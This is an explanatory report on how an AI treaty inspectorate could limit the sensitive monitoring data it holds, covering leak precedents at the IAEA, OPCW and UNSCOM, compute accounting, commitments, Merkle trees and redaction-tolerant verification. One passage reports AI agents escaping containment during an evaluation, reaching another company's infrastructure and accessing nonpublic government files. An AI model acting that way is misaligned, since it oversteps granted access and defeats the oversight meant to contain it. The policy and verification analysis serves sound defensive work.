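# Limiting the sensitive data an AI treaty inspectorate holds: on-site processing, information barriers and split keys

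## What an AI inspectorate would collect and how inspection data has leaked before

An AI treaty inspectorate would check whether states keep an international agreement on artificial intelligence, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material into weapons. It would need data from inside the data centres where companies and governments train and run AI models. An archive of that data might contain the models themselves, the questions customers asked them, and traces of military or intelligence work. Anyone who broke into the archive could steal sensitive data from every state that had admitted inspectors.

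Researchers have proposed several ways to limit what a break-in would expose. Computers at the facility can process the data and release only a short answer. An information barrier, equipment that weapons laboratories developed for checking nuclear warheads, can take a secret measurement and show the inspector only an agreed result. The inspectorate can keep a digital fingerprint of a record while the owner keeps the record itself. Or it can hold the record in encrypted form, with the key split between different parties. The drawback of all these methods is that when a state disputes the inspectorate's findings, the inspectorate may need evidence that it cannot read or never received.

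The *host* is the state or company whose AI facility is monitored, and the *inspectorate* is whoever does the checking, whether an international agency or a rival state's agency. Many papers call them the "prover" and the "verifier". One of these, *Verification for International AI Governance* by Harack, Trager and colleagues, adds that under some agreements every state is both at once. *Monitoring data* means everything the treaty's instruments record at a facility. The *verdict* is the short agreed answer that leaves the site: compliant, not compliant or undecided.

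No AI inspectorate exists as of early December 2026, and there is no public evidence that states are negotiating one. The nearest official steps are a UN appeal for talks and a dialogue between the United States and China, but neither has produced an announced right of inspection.

At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to begin discussing a risk framework that would include independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). His appeal is not binding, and Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“* found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. In September, Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported the creation of a bilateral "Super Intelligence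 Dialogue". Its aims are modest, and Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* lists them as shared testing practices, keeping human judgment in control and a direct channel for reporting serious incidents. President Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. His administration's accord with AI companies relies on external auditors, whom the companies themselves are to hire by the end of December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

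Interest in an AI inspectorate is further along than the diplomacy needed to create one. More than 30 political leaders have endorsed a call for an international AI agency, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), and *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) explores how far the United States and China could check each other. The material on AI inspection therefore comes from published designs and early prototypes, while the record of leaks comes from nuclear, chemical and biological inspection.

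That older record also hints at how large an AI archive might grow. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari reviewed 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other 95% of the time. Treaties with many members used inspectors from an institution 47.4% of the time, and these inspectors relied on remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states inspecting each other did. A broad AI treaty would probably use an institution, and institutions tend to keep cameras and sensors running.

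### Three rules and the data they call for

Imagine an agreement with three rules. Nobody may train a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Data centres may run only models on an approved list. And nobody may use AI for certain purposes, such as designing biological weapons.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that, whatever the rule, much of the work is establishing which models, data and code the host used, so that tests can run on them. They describe three technical sources for this information. AI chips could log traces of their own activity, network taps could intercept what the chips send to one another, and sensors could record physical quantities such as power use. Many of these technologies have yet to be built or seriously stress-tested.

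*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a way to verify the training limit called compute accounting. The host keeps a registry of what its chips did. The inspectorate checks the registry, partly by rerunning some of the declared jobs in a data centre that both sides trust. The host then shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run.

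Suppose a site has 10,000 chips, or 87.6 million chip-hours a year, and the inspectorate has confirmed what the chips did for 60 million of those hours. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the remaining 27.6 million chip-hours could hide a run of about 4 × 10^25 operations, which is under the limit. But three such sites working together could reach 1.2 × 10^26 and break it. Scher and Thiergart expect such distributed training to become a serious problem. Somebody has to add up the unconfirmed chip-hours across sites, which creates a data security risk because the totals, and perhaps the registries behind them, tend to end up in one place.

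A competitor who saw this registry would learn what the host is working on and how much it spends on each project. The repeat runs are more sensitive because they require the host's code and training data, and usually a saved copy of the partly trained model.

The approved list raises the different problem of showing that the model on the chips is the one the evaluators tested. Scher and Thiergart suggest running the model inside a trusted execution environment (a protected area of a processor meant to keep code and data hidden from the machine's owner), both in testing and in service, and comparing the two. They also discuss a secure processor beside each AI chip that saves snapshots of the chip's memory. Those snapshots can contain the model's weights, the learned numbers that define it. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up two terabytes, which fits on one ordinary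 drive. A leak of weights would be worse than a leak of a uranium store's records, because it would give the thief the model itself rather than information about it.

The ban on certain uses is the most intrusive of the three to verify, because the evidence is in what people ask a model and what it answers. An inspectorate searching this traffic for weapons work would also see medical questions, legal drafts and company plans, and might see the work of spies and soldiers. Harack and colleagues assume that militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI for sensitive purposes and that a future treaty might have to cover even those uses. They call the resulting difficulty the transparency-security trade-off, because the openness that would show compliance is believed to make a state less secure.

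Some monitoring data is sensitive under any rule. Camera images, chip counts and wiring plans reveal a facility's layout, which helps burglars and saboteurs. An inspectorate would also hold names. *Article X*, from a proposed treaty that no state has adopted, would require the inspecting agency to run confidential and optionally anonymous channels for whistleblowers and protect their identities. It would also require the agency to take precautions over commercial and state secrets, and inspectors to pass on only what is pertinent to the treaty. These duties are sensible, but a duty of confidence does not reduce the amount of data an intruder could find.

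### Break-ins, leaks and spying inspectors

Monitoring data can escape if an outsider breaks into the inspectorate, an insider leaks it, or the inspectorate is itself spying. A defence against one of these threats can be useless against another. For example, strong locks on the archive keep out burglars, but they do little to stop an employee with a pass and nothing to stop an inspectorate whose owners want the secrets for themselves.

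Outsiders are publicly known to have targeted inspection bodies at least twice. On 25 November 2012 a group calling itself Parastoo posted the contact details of more than a hundred experts who had worked with the IAEA, and urged them to press for an investigation of Israel's nuclear activities. The agency confirmed the theft and traced it to an old server that it had shut down some time before. It said it had no sign that the thieves had reached safeguards information, the confidential material that inspectors gather about states. The loss looks small next to what the agency holds, but a list of names in that field could endanger the people on it, since assassins had killed several Iranian nuclear scientists in the previous three years. For someone designing an inspectorate, the most useful detail is that the data leaked from a machine the agency no longer needed.

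The Russian operation against the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) was more professional, but it failed. Four officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, arrived in the Netherlands on diplomatic passports on 10 April 2018. Three days later, Dutch military intelligence caught them in a hotel car park beside the OPCW's headquarters in The Hague. The boot of their hired car contained equipment for intercepting nearby Wi-Fi traffic and capturing staff logins. The OPCW had just confirmed the identity of the nerve agent used in the Salisbury poisoning, which Britain blamed on Russia, and was preparing to investigate a suspected chemical attack in Douma, Syria. The Dutch government expelled the four men immediately, announced the case on 4 October and reported no loss of OPCW data. Russia denied the accusation.

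The attackers chose their target well. A stolen login gives access to everything its owner can open, so encrypting the files on the server would not have helped much. The only sure protection is to give each user access to little sensitive data.

Intruders may want to change data as well as read it. *Cybersecurity for Safeguards*, by Haddal, DeLand and colleagues, examines how attackers might get at the IAEA's monitoring equipment, and lists altered measurements and faked reports of a sensor's health among their possible goals. Either could lead the agency to a wrong conclusion about a state. The paper observes that equipment is usually fairly safe once it is installed in its owner's own facility. Inspection equipment lacks that protection because it operates in the host's facilities.

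The same paper finds openings for insiders at almost every stage of an instrument's life, from writing its specifications to shipping it. An AI inspectorate would also have a staffing problem. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put annual pay at $80,000 to $130,000 for IAEA and OPCW inspectors and $500,000 to $3 million for senior engineers in frontier AI development. They discuss this gap in terms of recruitment, but it could also lead to leaks, since an inspector who has spent two years reading one company's code could take a job with its rival and use what they remember.

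Proven insider leaks from inspectorates are hard to find in public, and the best-known recent case remains an allegation. In June 2025 Iranian media published what they said were captured Israeli documents and claimed these showed that the IAEA had given Israel the names of Iranian nuclear scientists, some of whom were later assassinated. No independent confirmation of the documents is public. Even if the claim is true, it leaves open whether an individual leaked the names or the agency cooperated. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June, and the United States joined in on 22 June. An Iranian law suspending cooperation with the agency came into force on 2 July, and within days the inspectors had left the country. The bombing would probably have led to this anyway, so the allegation's effect is impossible to measure, but it did give Iran a public argument for shutting the inspectors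 out. Only weeks before, the IAEA had complained that Iran had obtained confidential agency documents some years earlier.

There is a much better documented precedent for an inspectorate that spies. The UN Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) in 1991 to rid Iraq of its chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. The commission depended on member governments for staff, equipment and intelligence. Iraq accused it of espionage for years, and in early 1999 American newspapers, drawing on US officials, reported that the accusation was partly true. The commission had a remote monitoring system of cameras that sent pictures from Iraqi sites by radio. According to the *Washington Post*, US intelligence had for three years used this system as cover for equipment that listened in on the Iraqi military, reportedly without the knowledge of the commission's leaders.

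By then UNSCOM was finished in practice. Its inspectors had left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and Iraq never let them back. A year later the Security Council replaced it with a new body whose inspectors were UN employees rather than staff on loan from governments. Iraq had obstructed inspections long before the revelations, so they were not the only cause of the collapse. But they confirmed what Iraq had said all along, and every later host could cite them.

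UNSCOM should trouble designers of AI monitoring more than any other case. Its cameras did their official job while hidden equipment on the same network collected intelligence. A network tap between AI chips would be much closer to the host's secrets than those cameras were. A host that remembers this will want to take such a device apart before allowing it on site, and will care more about what the device can physically transmit than about the inspectorate's intentions.

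Four cases are weak evidence of how often inspectorates leak. None is known to have involved the theft of an inspectorate's main archive, but successful espionage tends to stay secret, so the public record probably understates leaks.

The AI models of 2026 make a breach more likely, though nobody has measured by how much. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* (2026) recounts how OpenAI's agents escaped containment during an evaluation in July and reached the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In September Australia's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had accessed nonpublic files on a government health statistics portal, though a later review found that it had accessed no sensitive personal data. Both incidents happened in testing. An intelligence service that deliberately aimed a system this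 capable at an inspectorate would not need to send a team in a hired car. There are also new doubts about encryption. On 3 December, CNA reports, the White House repeated its assessment that recent cryptographic discoveries by AI companies "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". But thezvi's newsletter *AI #197* describes the government and eight large technology companies urging a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. The two messages are compatible, because a thief could copy an encrypted archive now and read it if the cipher fails in ten years.

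### Encryption, signatures and hashes

Nearly every design for protecting monitoring data combines three cryptographic tools, and they do quite different jobs.

Encryption scrambles a record so that only someone with the key can read it. Suppose a power meter records 471 kilowatts and the key is the random number 956. The archive adds the two digit by digit, drops anything carried, and stores the result, 327 (4 + 9 gives 3, 7 + 5 gives 2, and 1 + 6 gives 7). Someone with the key can subtract it in the same way to recover 471. The 327 alone reveals nothing about the reading, because every three-digit reading would produce 327 under some key. This perfect secrecy requires a fresh random key as long as the message for each message, so practical systems use one short key for a lot of data and rely on the key being hard to find. Many also use a pair of keys, a public one that encrypts and a private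 one that decrypts, so a camera can encrypt its pictures without containing the key that decrypts them.

A digital signature lets people check who issued a record and whether anyone has changed it since, but it does not hide the contents. In a toy version of RSA, a widely used scheme, the public numbers are 33 and 3 and the private number is 7. To sign the value 4, the meter computes 4^7 = 16,384, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16. Anyone can check this signature with the public numbers by computing 16^3 = 4,096, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 33. If somebody had changed the record to 5, the check would fail. Real keys are hundreds of digits long, and their security depends on how hard it is to work out the private number from the public ones. An inspectorate wants both encryption and signatures, since encryption alone does not show that a record is genuine.

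A hash is a short fingerprint of a record that changes if any bit of the record changes. The common function SHA-256 turns an input of practically any length into 64 characters. For "hello" they begin 2cf24dba, and for "Hello" they begin 185f8db3. Nobody can run the function backwards to recover the record. Haddal and colleagues recommend using hashes to check that nobody has tampered with an instrument's software on the way to a site, and they advise obtaining the hash by a different route from the software. They also advise against the older functions MD5 and SHA-1, which attackers have learned to exploit. A fingerprint meant to last for decades therefore needs a plan for the possibility that its hash function may become insecure.

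A hash can fail to hide monitoring data that has few possible values. A thief who finds the hash of a three-digit power reading can hash all thousand possible readings and see which one matches. Commitments, which are values that fix a record's content without revealing it, are therefore usually made by adding random digits to the record before hashing it.

Cryptography affects who can read or forge inspection data, but the inspectorate must still decide how much data to collect and keep. Keeping more helps it investigate later allegations but also exposes more to theft. Suppose it keeps only the word "compliant" from a site, and three years later a defector says that the host ran a forbidden training job in the spring of the inspection. The inspectorate would have no registry or power curve to compare with his story. If it had kept those records, it could check them, but anyone who had broken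 in during those three years could have read them too.

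## Deciding what data to hold for each treaty rule

Nuclear treaties already require inspectorates to collect as little data as they can. The *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (CTBTO, 2022) bans nuclear test explosions and lets the organisation that checks compliance, the CTBTO in Vienna, request only the data it needs. *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (IAEA, 1972), the model for the IAEA's agreements with states, limits the agency to "the minimum amount of information and data" its work requires. Despite these similar duties, the two bodies handle their data in opposite ways.

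The CTBTO gives every member state the raw readings from its sensors and leaves the states to judge whether an event was a nuclear test. Its stations record tremors, underwater sound and very low-frequency sound in the air, and they sample the air for radioactive particles. This data is suitable for sharing because it contains few secrets. A seismometer in one country can pick up an explosion in another, and many states have their own seismometers. A member that doubts the organisation's analysis can redo it. Inspectors on the ground might see things unrelated to testing, so the test-ban treaty has separate rules on managed access that let a state shield sensitive places.

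The IAEA, by contrast, may not pass what it learns about a state to any other state, organisation or person, except its governing board and the staff who need the information for their work. The agency also draws the conclusion about each state itself. According to *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026), it does this roughly once a year by comparing the state's declarations with inspectors' findings and other sources such as news reports. This arrangement suits data about the inside of particular plants, which could help a commercial rival or a saboteur, but other governments have to trust a conclusion they cannot reproduce from the data.

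Most AI monitoring data resembles the IAEA's, since it comes from inside a facility and describes the owner's business. If an AI inspectorate copied the CTBTO's policy of sharing its data with every member state, it would give them customer conversations.

### Five questions for each rule

A duty to collect the minimum data achieves little until someone works out what that minimum is. For each rule, a designer can write down the exact question the inspectorate must answer, the least data that answers it, whom a leak would harm, how long the inspectorate needs the data, and where it must be kept. It helps to start with the question, because a vague one can justify collecting almost anything.

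To check a limit of 10^26 operations on any training run, the inspectorate can ask whether the host's unconfirmed chip-hours, added up over all its sites, could contain a run above the limit. Answering this takes only a total from each site, such as the 27.6 million chip-hours in the earlier example. A broader question, such as whether the training at a site is acceptable, would justify copying all of the host's code. Similarly, under the IAEA's model agreement, the agency's technical conclusion for each area of a plant is the amount of nuclear material unaccounted for over a period, with the limits of accuracy. If 200 AI sites reported monthly, headquarters would receive 2,400 totals a year. Only these totals have to be brought together, and the registries behind them can stay where they are. The inspectorate should keep the totals for years, since a host could pause a hidden run and resume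 it from a saved copy.

The totals are of little use unless the inspectorate also knows how many chips each site has. Krawec suggests a confidential hardware inventory, modelled on the itemised lists of nuclear material that the IAEA receives. It would cover chips, servers, memory, storage, networking and cooling. She rates its feasibility as low for now because no central body exists to require it. For the training limit, an inventory of chips and perhaps network links would be enough. Cooling system details would probably help a saboteur more than the inspectorate.

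To check compliance with the approved list, inspectors must establish whether every model on the chips matched one that the evaluators had passed. Headquarters needs a hash of each approved model and the result of each comparison, and the weights can stay at the site. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft by Cankaya from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives a similar rule as an example. Developers would have to give an independent body a cryptographic commitment to every saved version of a model and to the data that trained it, without revealing either. If the developer had published the model, though, anyone who stole the hashes could hash the public file and find out which sites were running it.

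The ban on certain uses is harder to turn into a question, because somebody has to decide what counts as weapons work. A workable question would be whether any exchange in a sample contains a task on a list of forbidden tasks. The minimum data needed to answer it is the text of the sampled exchanges.

Baker and colleagues suggest ways to avoid gathering all that text in one place. Large customers could keep their own logs and submit them on request. Customers with very little data could vouch for it themselves, since a large violation would require an impractical number of them to collude. Baker and colleagues point out that small customers might not notice if the host served them a smaller model than it declared, which would make the accounting of chip-hours wrong. The exemption also works poorly for a ban on particular uses, because a single small customer might be the one designing a weapon.

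The table sets out the answers for all three rules. The periods are illustrative, and negotiators would certainly argue about them.

| Rule | Exact question | Least data | Whom a leak would harm | How long | Where |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training run above 10^26 operations | Could unconfirmed chip-hours across the host's sites contain one? | Chip count and unconfirmed chip-hours for each site | The host, mildly, as rivals learn its capacity | Five years | Totals at headquarters; registry, code and training data at the site |
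| Approved models only | Did every model on the chips match a hash on the list? | A hash of each approved model and the result of each comparison | The host, slightly for hashes and severely for weights | While the model is in service, plus two years | Hashes and results at headquarters; weights at the site |
| No banned uses | Does any sampled exchange contain a forbidden task? | Text of the sampled exchanges | Customers, their patients and clients, military and intelligence users | 30 days, or until an investigation ends | Text at the site; verdict at headquarters |

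### Coarse or detailed evidence

A host could admit an inspectorate much more safely if the inspectorate could check every rule with coarse data, such as total computing or power use. A thief would gain little from a year of power readings, and the host would never have to show its code.

Some rules can be checked with little sensitive data. If an agreement only capped the computing power each party may own, Baker and colleagues note, the inspectorate could ask for declarations and look for undeclared chips without collecting anything about what the chips do. Scher and Thiergart favour a physical restriction that also needs no access to code. A host might divide its chips into groups of 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones leading out. The slow links could carry text answers to customers but not the weight updates that chips exchange during a large distributed training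 run. Inspectors would check the cables and switches.

Coarse measurements can also give some idea of what chips are doing. Cankaya describes a demonstration by Hausenloy and Li in which an AI inspector used power, temperature, memory and similar readings to tell training from ordinary use and to classify models by size. Scher and Thiergart think that classifying work from readings such as power would probably be difficult if the government wanted to cheat. It might become feasible if the host granted temporary access to its code, so that the inspectorate could learn what each kind of work looks like.

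Cankaya's objection would hold even if nobody tampered with the readings. He expects that a model's total training operations, or the split between training and ordinary use, would reveal little about compliance with rules on which models may run and for what. Power readings have the same limitation. Two sites running the same approved model could each draw 20 megawatts and have identical power curves, even if one was helping with homework and the other with nerve agents. He therefore wants evidence that identifies every forward pass, a single run of the model's calculation that in a chatbot typically produces a word or part of one. He thinks an approved model put to a banned use is the hardest violation to catch, and that a system able to detect it could also detect unapproved models and covert training.

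Baker and colleagues also think the split between training and ordinary use is too coarse for most of the rules they study. They add that developers may increasingly use models to write training data, so ordinary use can be part of training.

The objection is persuasive for the approved list and the banned uses. It is weaker for the training limit, because that rule is about a total, although confirming the declared part of the total still takes detailed records at the site. Cankaya's own solution would also create the most sensitive collection of records in any of these designs, which is why he leaves it with the host. He asks whether identifying every forward pass is "trying too much". Negotiators could reasonably decide that it is and choose blunter rules, such as a cap on chips, which a state that fears leaks might prefer to a system that records its citizens' conversations with AI.

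### Five ways of holding the data

After settling what data each rule needs, the designer has to choose how the inspectorate will hold it. A simple way to compare the five main options is to ask what a thief would get by copying everything at headquarters.

With a *readable archive*, he gets all of it. This option is also the most convenient for inspectors, who can search old records and compare sites whenever they like.

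The inspectorate can instead keep an *archive under its own key*. The IAEA already protects incoming files this way. Murray, Mock and colleagues explain in *How the State Declarations Portal Provides A Secure Communication Channel* that an official encrypts each file with the agency's public key before uploading it, and the agency decrypts it only inside its secure internal network. By mid-2021, 94 states were using the portal. It had received 3,551 submissions in about four years, but the agency registered 23,682 official communications in 2020 alone, so most still came by other routes. A thief who copied the portal's outer server would get encrypted files. A thief who copied everything at headquarters would probably get the key too and could then read the whole archive, unless the key was stored in hardware he could not copy.

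An *archive under a split key* removes that weakness. A thief who takes the encrypted records and the inspectorate's share of the key still cannot read them without the host's share.

Alternatively, headquarters can hold *commitments only*, which are fingerprints of the records, while the host keeps the records themselves. A thief would then get only the fingerprints, which might reveal how many records each site produced and when. In Cankaya's design, confidential data never leaves the facility, even in encrypted form. The IAEA's model agreement contains an older version of the idea. A state may ask inspectors to examine particularly sensitive design information on its own premises, provided the information remains available for them to re-examine. But the agreement does not provide for a fingerprint, so an inspector who returned years later would have to trust that the drawings were the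 same ones.

The most protective choice is to hold *verdicts only*. Someone who stole the data would get a list of sites and their verdicts. One verdict a day from a site is less than 100 bytes of information a year, although leaking an unpublished "not compliant" could still cause a diplomatic crisis. An inspectorate could ask for somewhat fuller answers than yes or no. Baker and colleagues point out that such answers could still be far smaller than the weights of a large model, which may take up terabytes, but they warn that even a few kilobytes might reveal an algorithm or some of the training data.

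An inspectorate can use several of these at once. It might keep chip-hour totals under its own key, because staff have to add them up and a leak would do limited harm. It could hold commitments for the approved list. It could hold verdicts for banned uses, with commitments to the underlying exchanges in case somebody disputes a verdict.

### Keeping less for less time

Deleting and sampling records can greatly shrink an archive before anyone uses cryptography. Suppose a facility produces 10 million records a day and the inspectorate copies them all into a readable archive. A thief who broke in after a year would find 3.65 billion records. If the inspectorate deleted each record after 30 days, the thief would find 300 million, about 8% as many. If it instead kept a random sample of 1,000 records a day for the whole year, the thief would find 365,000, or 30,000 if it also deleted each sampled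 record after 30 days.

Deletion has to include backups and retired machines, as the IAEA's old server showed. It also gives little protection against an intruder who stays in the system. Someone who copied each day's records for a year without being noticed would collect all 3.65 billion despite the 30-day rule, but only 365,000 if the inspectorate held just a sample.

Researchers disagree about how long to keep records, though storage cost is a minor factor. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing usage data adds roughly 0.01% or less to the cost of processing it with a large model. They suggest keeping it for perhaps a few days, especially when checks find nothing wrong. Such short periods have a precedent. According to Cankaya, until May 2026 US rules required civilian agencies at the highest logging level to keep full copies of their network traffic for 72 hours. Cankaya would keep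 AI records for longer, because the inspectorate could then search them again with better software, and a cheat would have to anticipate tools that did not yet exist. The host would store the records, so keeping them longer would not increase the amount of data that could leak from headquarters. However, Baker and colleagues warn that storage by an AI company carries its own risk of leaks and may conflict with data protection law. Some companies also let customers choose to have nothing retained.

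Sampling also loses evidence, which matters most for violations that involve few records. In the example, each record has a one in 10,000 chance of selection. If a host broke the rules in 100 records every day, the chance that a year's sample would include at least one of them is about 97% (1 − 0.9999^36,500), though the inspectorate would still have to recognise it. If a customer needed only 50 exchanges to design a weapon, the chance that the sample would include any of them is 0.5%. Sampling therefore works much better for the training limit and the approved list, where a serious violation would probably keep many chips busy for weeks, than for banned uses.

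The number of records can be a poor measure of the harm a theft would do. Suppose 100 of the 10 million daily records are saved copies of a model. By the same arithmetic, there is a 97% chance that the year's sample contains at least one, so a thief could still get the model even though the inspectorate keeps only one record in 10,000. If the other sampled records are text of about two kilobytes each, they fill less than a gigabyte in total, while the trillion-weight model mentioned earlier takes up two terabytes. A designer should therefore remove weights from anything bound for headquarters before drawing a sample, and judge an archive by the record that would do the most harm if stolen.

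Who picks the sample also matters. If the host keeps only records whose hashes fall within an agreed range, the selection looks random, but Baker and colleagues warn that the host could make tiny changes to a record until its hash landed where the host wanted. If the inspectorate instead picks records while the chips are working, the host might behave differently once it knows which ones have been chosen. Baker and colleagues consider it more feasible for the host to supply hashes of its data and for the inspectorate to choose among them blindly, then tell the host which records to store for later analysis.

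## Recording evidence without taking a copy of it

A host that keeps its own records could rewrite an awkward one before the inspectorate asks for it. To prevent undetected changes, the host can give the inspectorate a cryptographic commitment to each record when the record is made. The inspectorate can then check, even three years later, whether the record still matches the commitment.

### How a commitment works

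To commit to a record m, the host picks a random value r, hashes the two together and hands over the result:

C = H(r, m)

H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and r might be 32 random bytes. The host keeps r and m secret. To open the commitment later, the host reveals both, and anyone can recompute the hash and check that it matches the commitment.

A commitment has to be *hiding*, which means that someone with C but not r learns nothing about m. In a strict test, an attacker writes two records, receives a commitment to one of them and guesses which one it contains. The scheme passes if no attacker with realistic computing power does noticeably better than a coin toss. A commitment also has to be *binding*, which means that the host cannot find a different record m′ and a value r′ that give the same C. Even a small detail, such as letting the length of r vary, can break binding. A host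 that had joined r = 12 to m = 345 could later claim that r was 123 and the record was 45, since both give 12345.

The random value protects records that are easy to guess, such as the power reading in the first section. A chatbot's answers can be nearly as easy to guess. Chatbots often send their answers one token (a word or part of one) at a time, and a typical model chooses each token from about 200,000. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) points out that if every token got its own hash, an attacker could hash all 200,000 in advance and look up each token of each answer. A stolen archive of such hashes would reveal about as much as the text itself.

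Longer passages are harder to guess. A Bitcoin-mining chip computes about 200 trillion hashes a second. At that speed, an attacker could try every three-token sequence in 40 seconds and every four-token sequence in about three months. But real sentences are more predictable than random tokens. If only 1,000 tokens could plausibly come next at each step, an attacker working at the same speed could try every six-token sequence in under an hour and a half.

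With 32 random bytes in r, the attacker would have to try about 10^77 values of r for each guess, so even a one-word record is safe. Cankaya and colleagues leave r out and instead suggest sending at least ten tokens at a time or hashing about 100 network packets together. That is probably enough for ordinary conversation, but length does not help if the attacker already has a copy of the content, such as a published model or a standard form. Including r would protect those records too, but the host would have to supply a random value for every hash and store it with the record.

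### One value for ten million records

If a facility makes 10 million records a day, storing a 32-byte hash of each one takes 320 megabytes a day. With a Merkle tree, the inspectorate can store just 32 bytes a day instead.

The host joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves 5 million hashes. It repeats this until one hash remains, the *root*. Changing any of the 10 million records changes that record's hash and every hash computed from it, including the root.

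The host can also prove that a single record belongs to the tree without showing the others. In a tree of eight records, a to h, the host proves that b belongs by supplying b, the hash of a, the combined hash of c and d, and the combined hash of e to h. The inspectorate hashes b, joins the result to the hash of a and hashes again, then repeats this with each of the other two hashes. If b is genuine, the final hash matches the root the inspectorate already holds. Each doubling of the number of records adds one hash to the proof. Ten million is between 2^23 and 2^24, so a proof for one of the day's records needs about 24 hashes, or 768 bytes.

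Each proof includes the hash of a neighbouring record. If that record is easy to guess, the inspectorate could work out its contents from the hash, so every record needs to be hashed with its own random value.

A year of daily roots takes up less than 12 kilobytes and would fit on a few printed pages. But an inspectorate holding only roots depends on the host to keep the hashes as well as the records. If the host lost a record and its hash, the gap in the tree would also make some of its other proofs for that day fail. The inspectorate could avoid this by storing all the hashes, which would take up about 117 gigabytes a year.

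### Declarations that a state can open piece by piece

Arms control researchers first studied commitments as a way for a state to declare its weapons without giving a rival a list of targets. Perry (2025), in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, traces the idea to a 2005 report by the US National Academies, which described exchanging hashed declarations and revealing them gradually. Philippe, Glaser and Felten (2018), in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, worked out how North Korea could make and gradually reveal such a declaration.

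The United States wanted a complete declaration of North Korea's nuclear sites, and North Korea had reason to fear that the list would be used to guide an attack if the talks collapsed. Under the proposal, North Korea would lay a grid over its map with a point roughly every mile, 151,200 points in all. Each point would have its own commitment at the bottom of a Merkle tree, either to the details of a site or to there being no site at that point. North Korea would hand over only the root of the tree. Philippe and colleagues expected 100 to 200 real sites, and nobody else could tell the commitments for those sites from the commitments for empty points.

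North Korea would then open one point at a time as the talks progressed, and inspectors would visit to check each entry. It could also open a single entry in stages. The first stage would reveal the facility's type and status. The number of warheads and the amounts of uranium and plutonium would stay hidden in a second commitment, which North Korea could open just before the visit. If the United States suspected a site that North Korea had not revealed, it could name the coordinates and ask North Korea to open that point. An empty entry would lead to a special inspection, so leaving a site out would be risky.

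Each entry would also include a random number from the inspectors. North Korea could not have known the number in advance, so including it would prove that North Korea made the commitment after receiving the number.

The two sides might not trust the same hash function, since each could suspect a hidden weakness in the one the other prefers. Philippe and colleagues propose combining two functions so that the result is secure if either one is. Writing the two hashes side by side would keep the commitment binding, because a forger would have to defeat both functions at once. But it could make the commitment less hiding, because a flaw in either function might expose the record, so cryptographers have designed more careful combinations. The same method helps when a function ages, because a state that begins to doubt it can commit to the same declaration again with a new one. The state would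 probably have time to do so, since researchers expected the first collision in SHA-1 (two different files with the same hash) for many years before anyone produced it.

Perry's own system pairs hash functions from the American and Russian standards. It also tracks each warhead by chaining its commitments together, which stops a state from secretly changing the warhead's recorded history. The developers showed a prototype to the US State Department in 2023, but no treaty is known to use it.

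An AI treaty could use an escrow for declarations of data centres and chips. Monitoring data is harder to handle this way, because it arrives continuously and the host could alter it before committing to it. A machine therefore has to hash or sign the data as soon as it appears.

### Letting the host remove secrets

A host may agree to sensors and cameras only if it can check their output first and remove anything secret. Ordinary digital signatures complicate this because blacking out one corner of a signed photograph invalidates the signature for the whole file.

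*Novel Authentication of Monitoring Data* (Benz, Tolk and Tanner, 2014) describes the Red Box, a device then under development for the US government at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. It checks that readings come from genuine monitoring equipment, signs them and passes them to the host. The host reviews the data, redacts it if necessary and forwards it to the inspectors, who can still confirm that it is authentic.

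Hughes (2021), in *Review and Redaction-Tolerant Image Verification Using Cryptographic Methods*, shows how a Merkle tree lets an inspector verify a photograph after part of it has been redacted. A small computer attached to the camera cuts each photograph into eight pieces, hashes them and gives the inspector the tree's root straight away. If the host later wants to withhold one piece, it supplies that piece's hash instead, and the inspector can still rebuild the root from that hash and the other seven pieces. Hughes tested this on a photograph from a 2017 inspection exercise, treating a sheet of paper that one person was carrying as secret and withholding the piece that showed it. The rest of the photograph still passed the check.

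Hughes hashes the pieces without adding a random value. This is probably safe for photographs, because an attacker would have to guess the exact value of every pixel, but it would be unsafe for a log file in which the withheld piece was a single number.

A hash also cannot show that a photograph is genuine. A host could load false pictures into the camera before the inspection, and the inspector would receive valid hashes of them. Hughes suggests that inspectors bring an object the host has never seen and include it in the picture, or choose the exact second when each picture is taken. He accepts that a sophisticated host might still insert the object into a prepared image.

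*The Hash Box* (Hughes, Boydston and colleagues, 2023) describes the next device, a simpler prototype costing about $100. It reads a memory card, hashes every file on it and shows one 32-byte value on a small screen for both sides to write down. In a demonstration, a computer calculated the same value from the original files, and again from a set in which one file had been replaced by its hash. The values no longer matched after someone drew a red circle on a jacket lapel in one picture.

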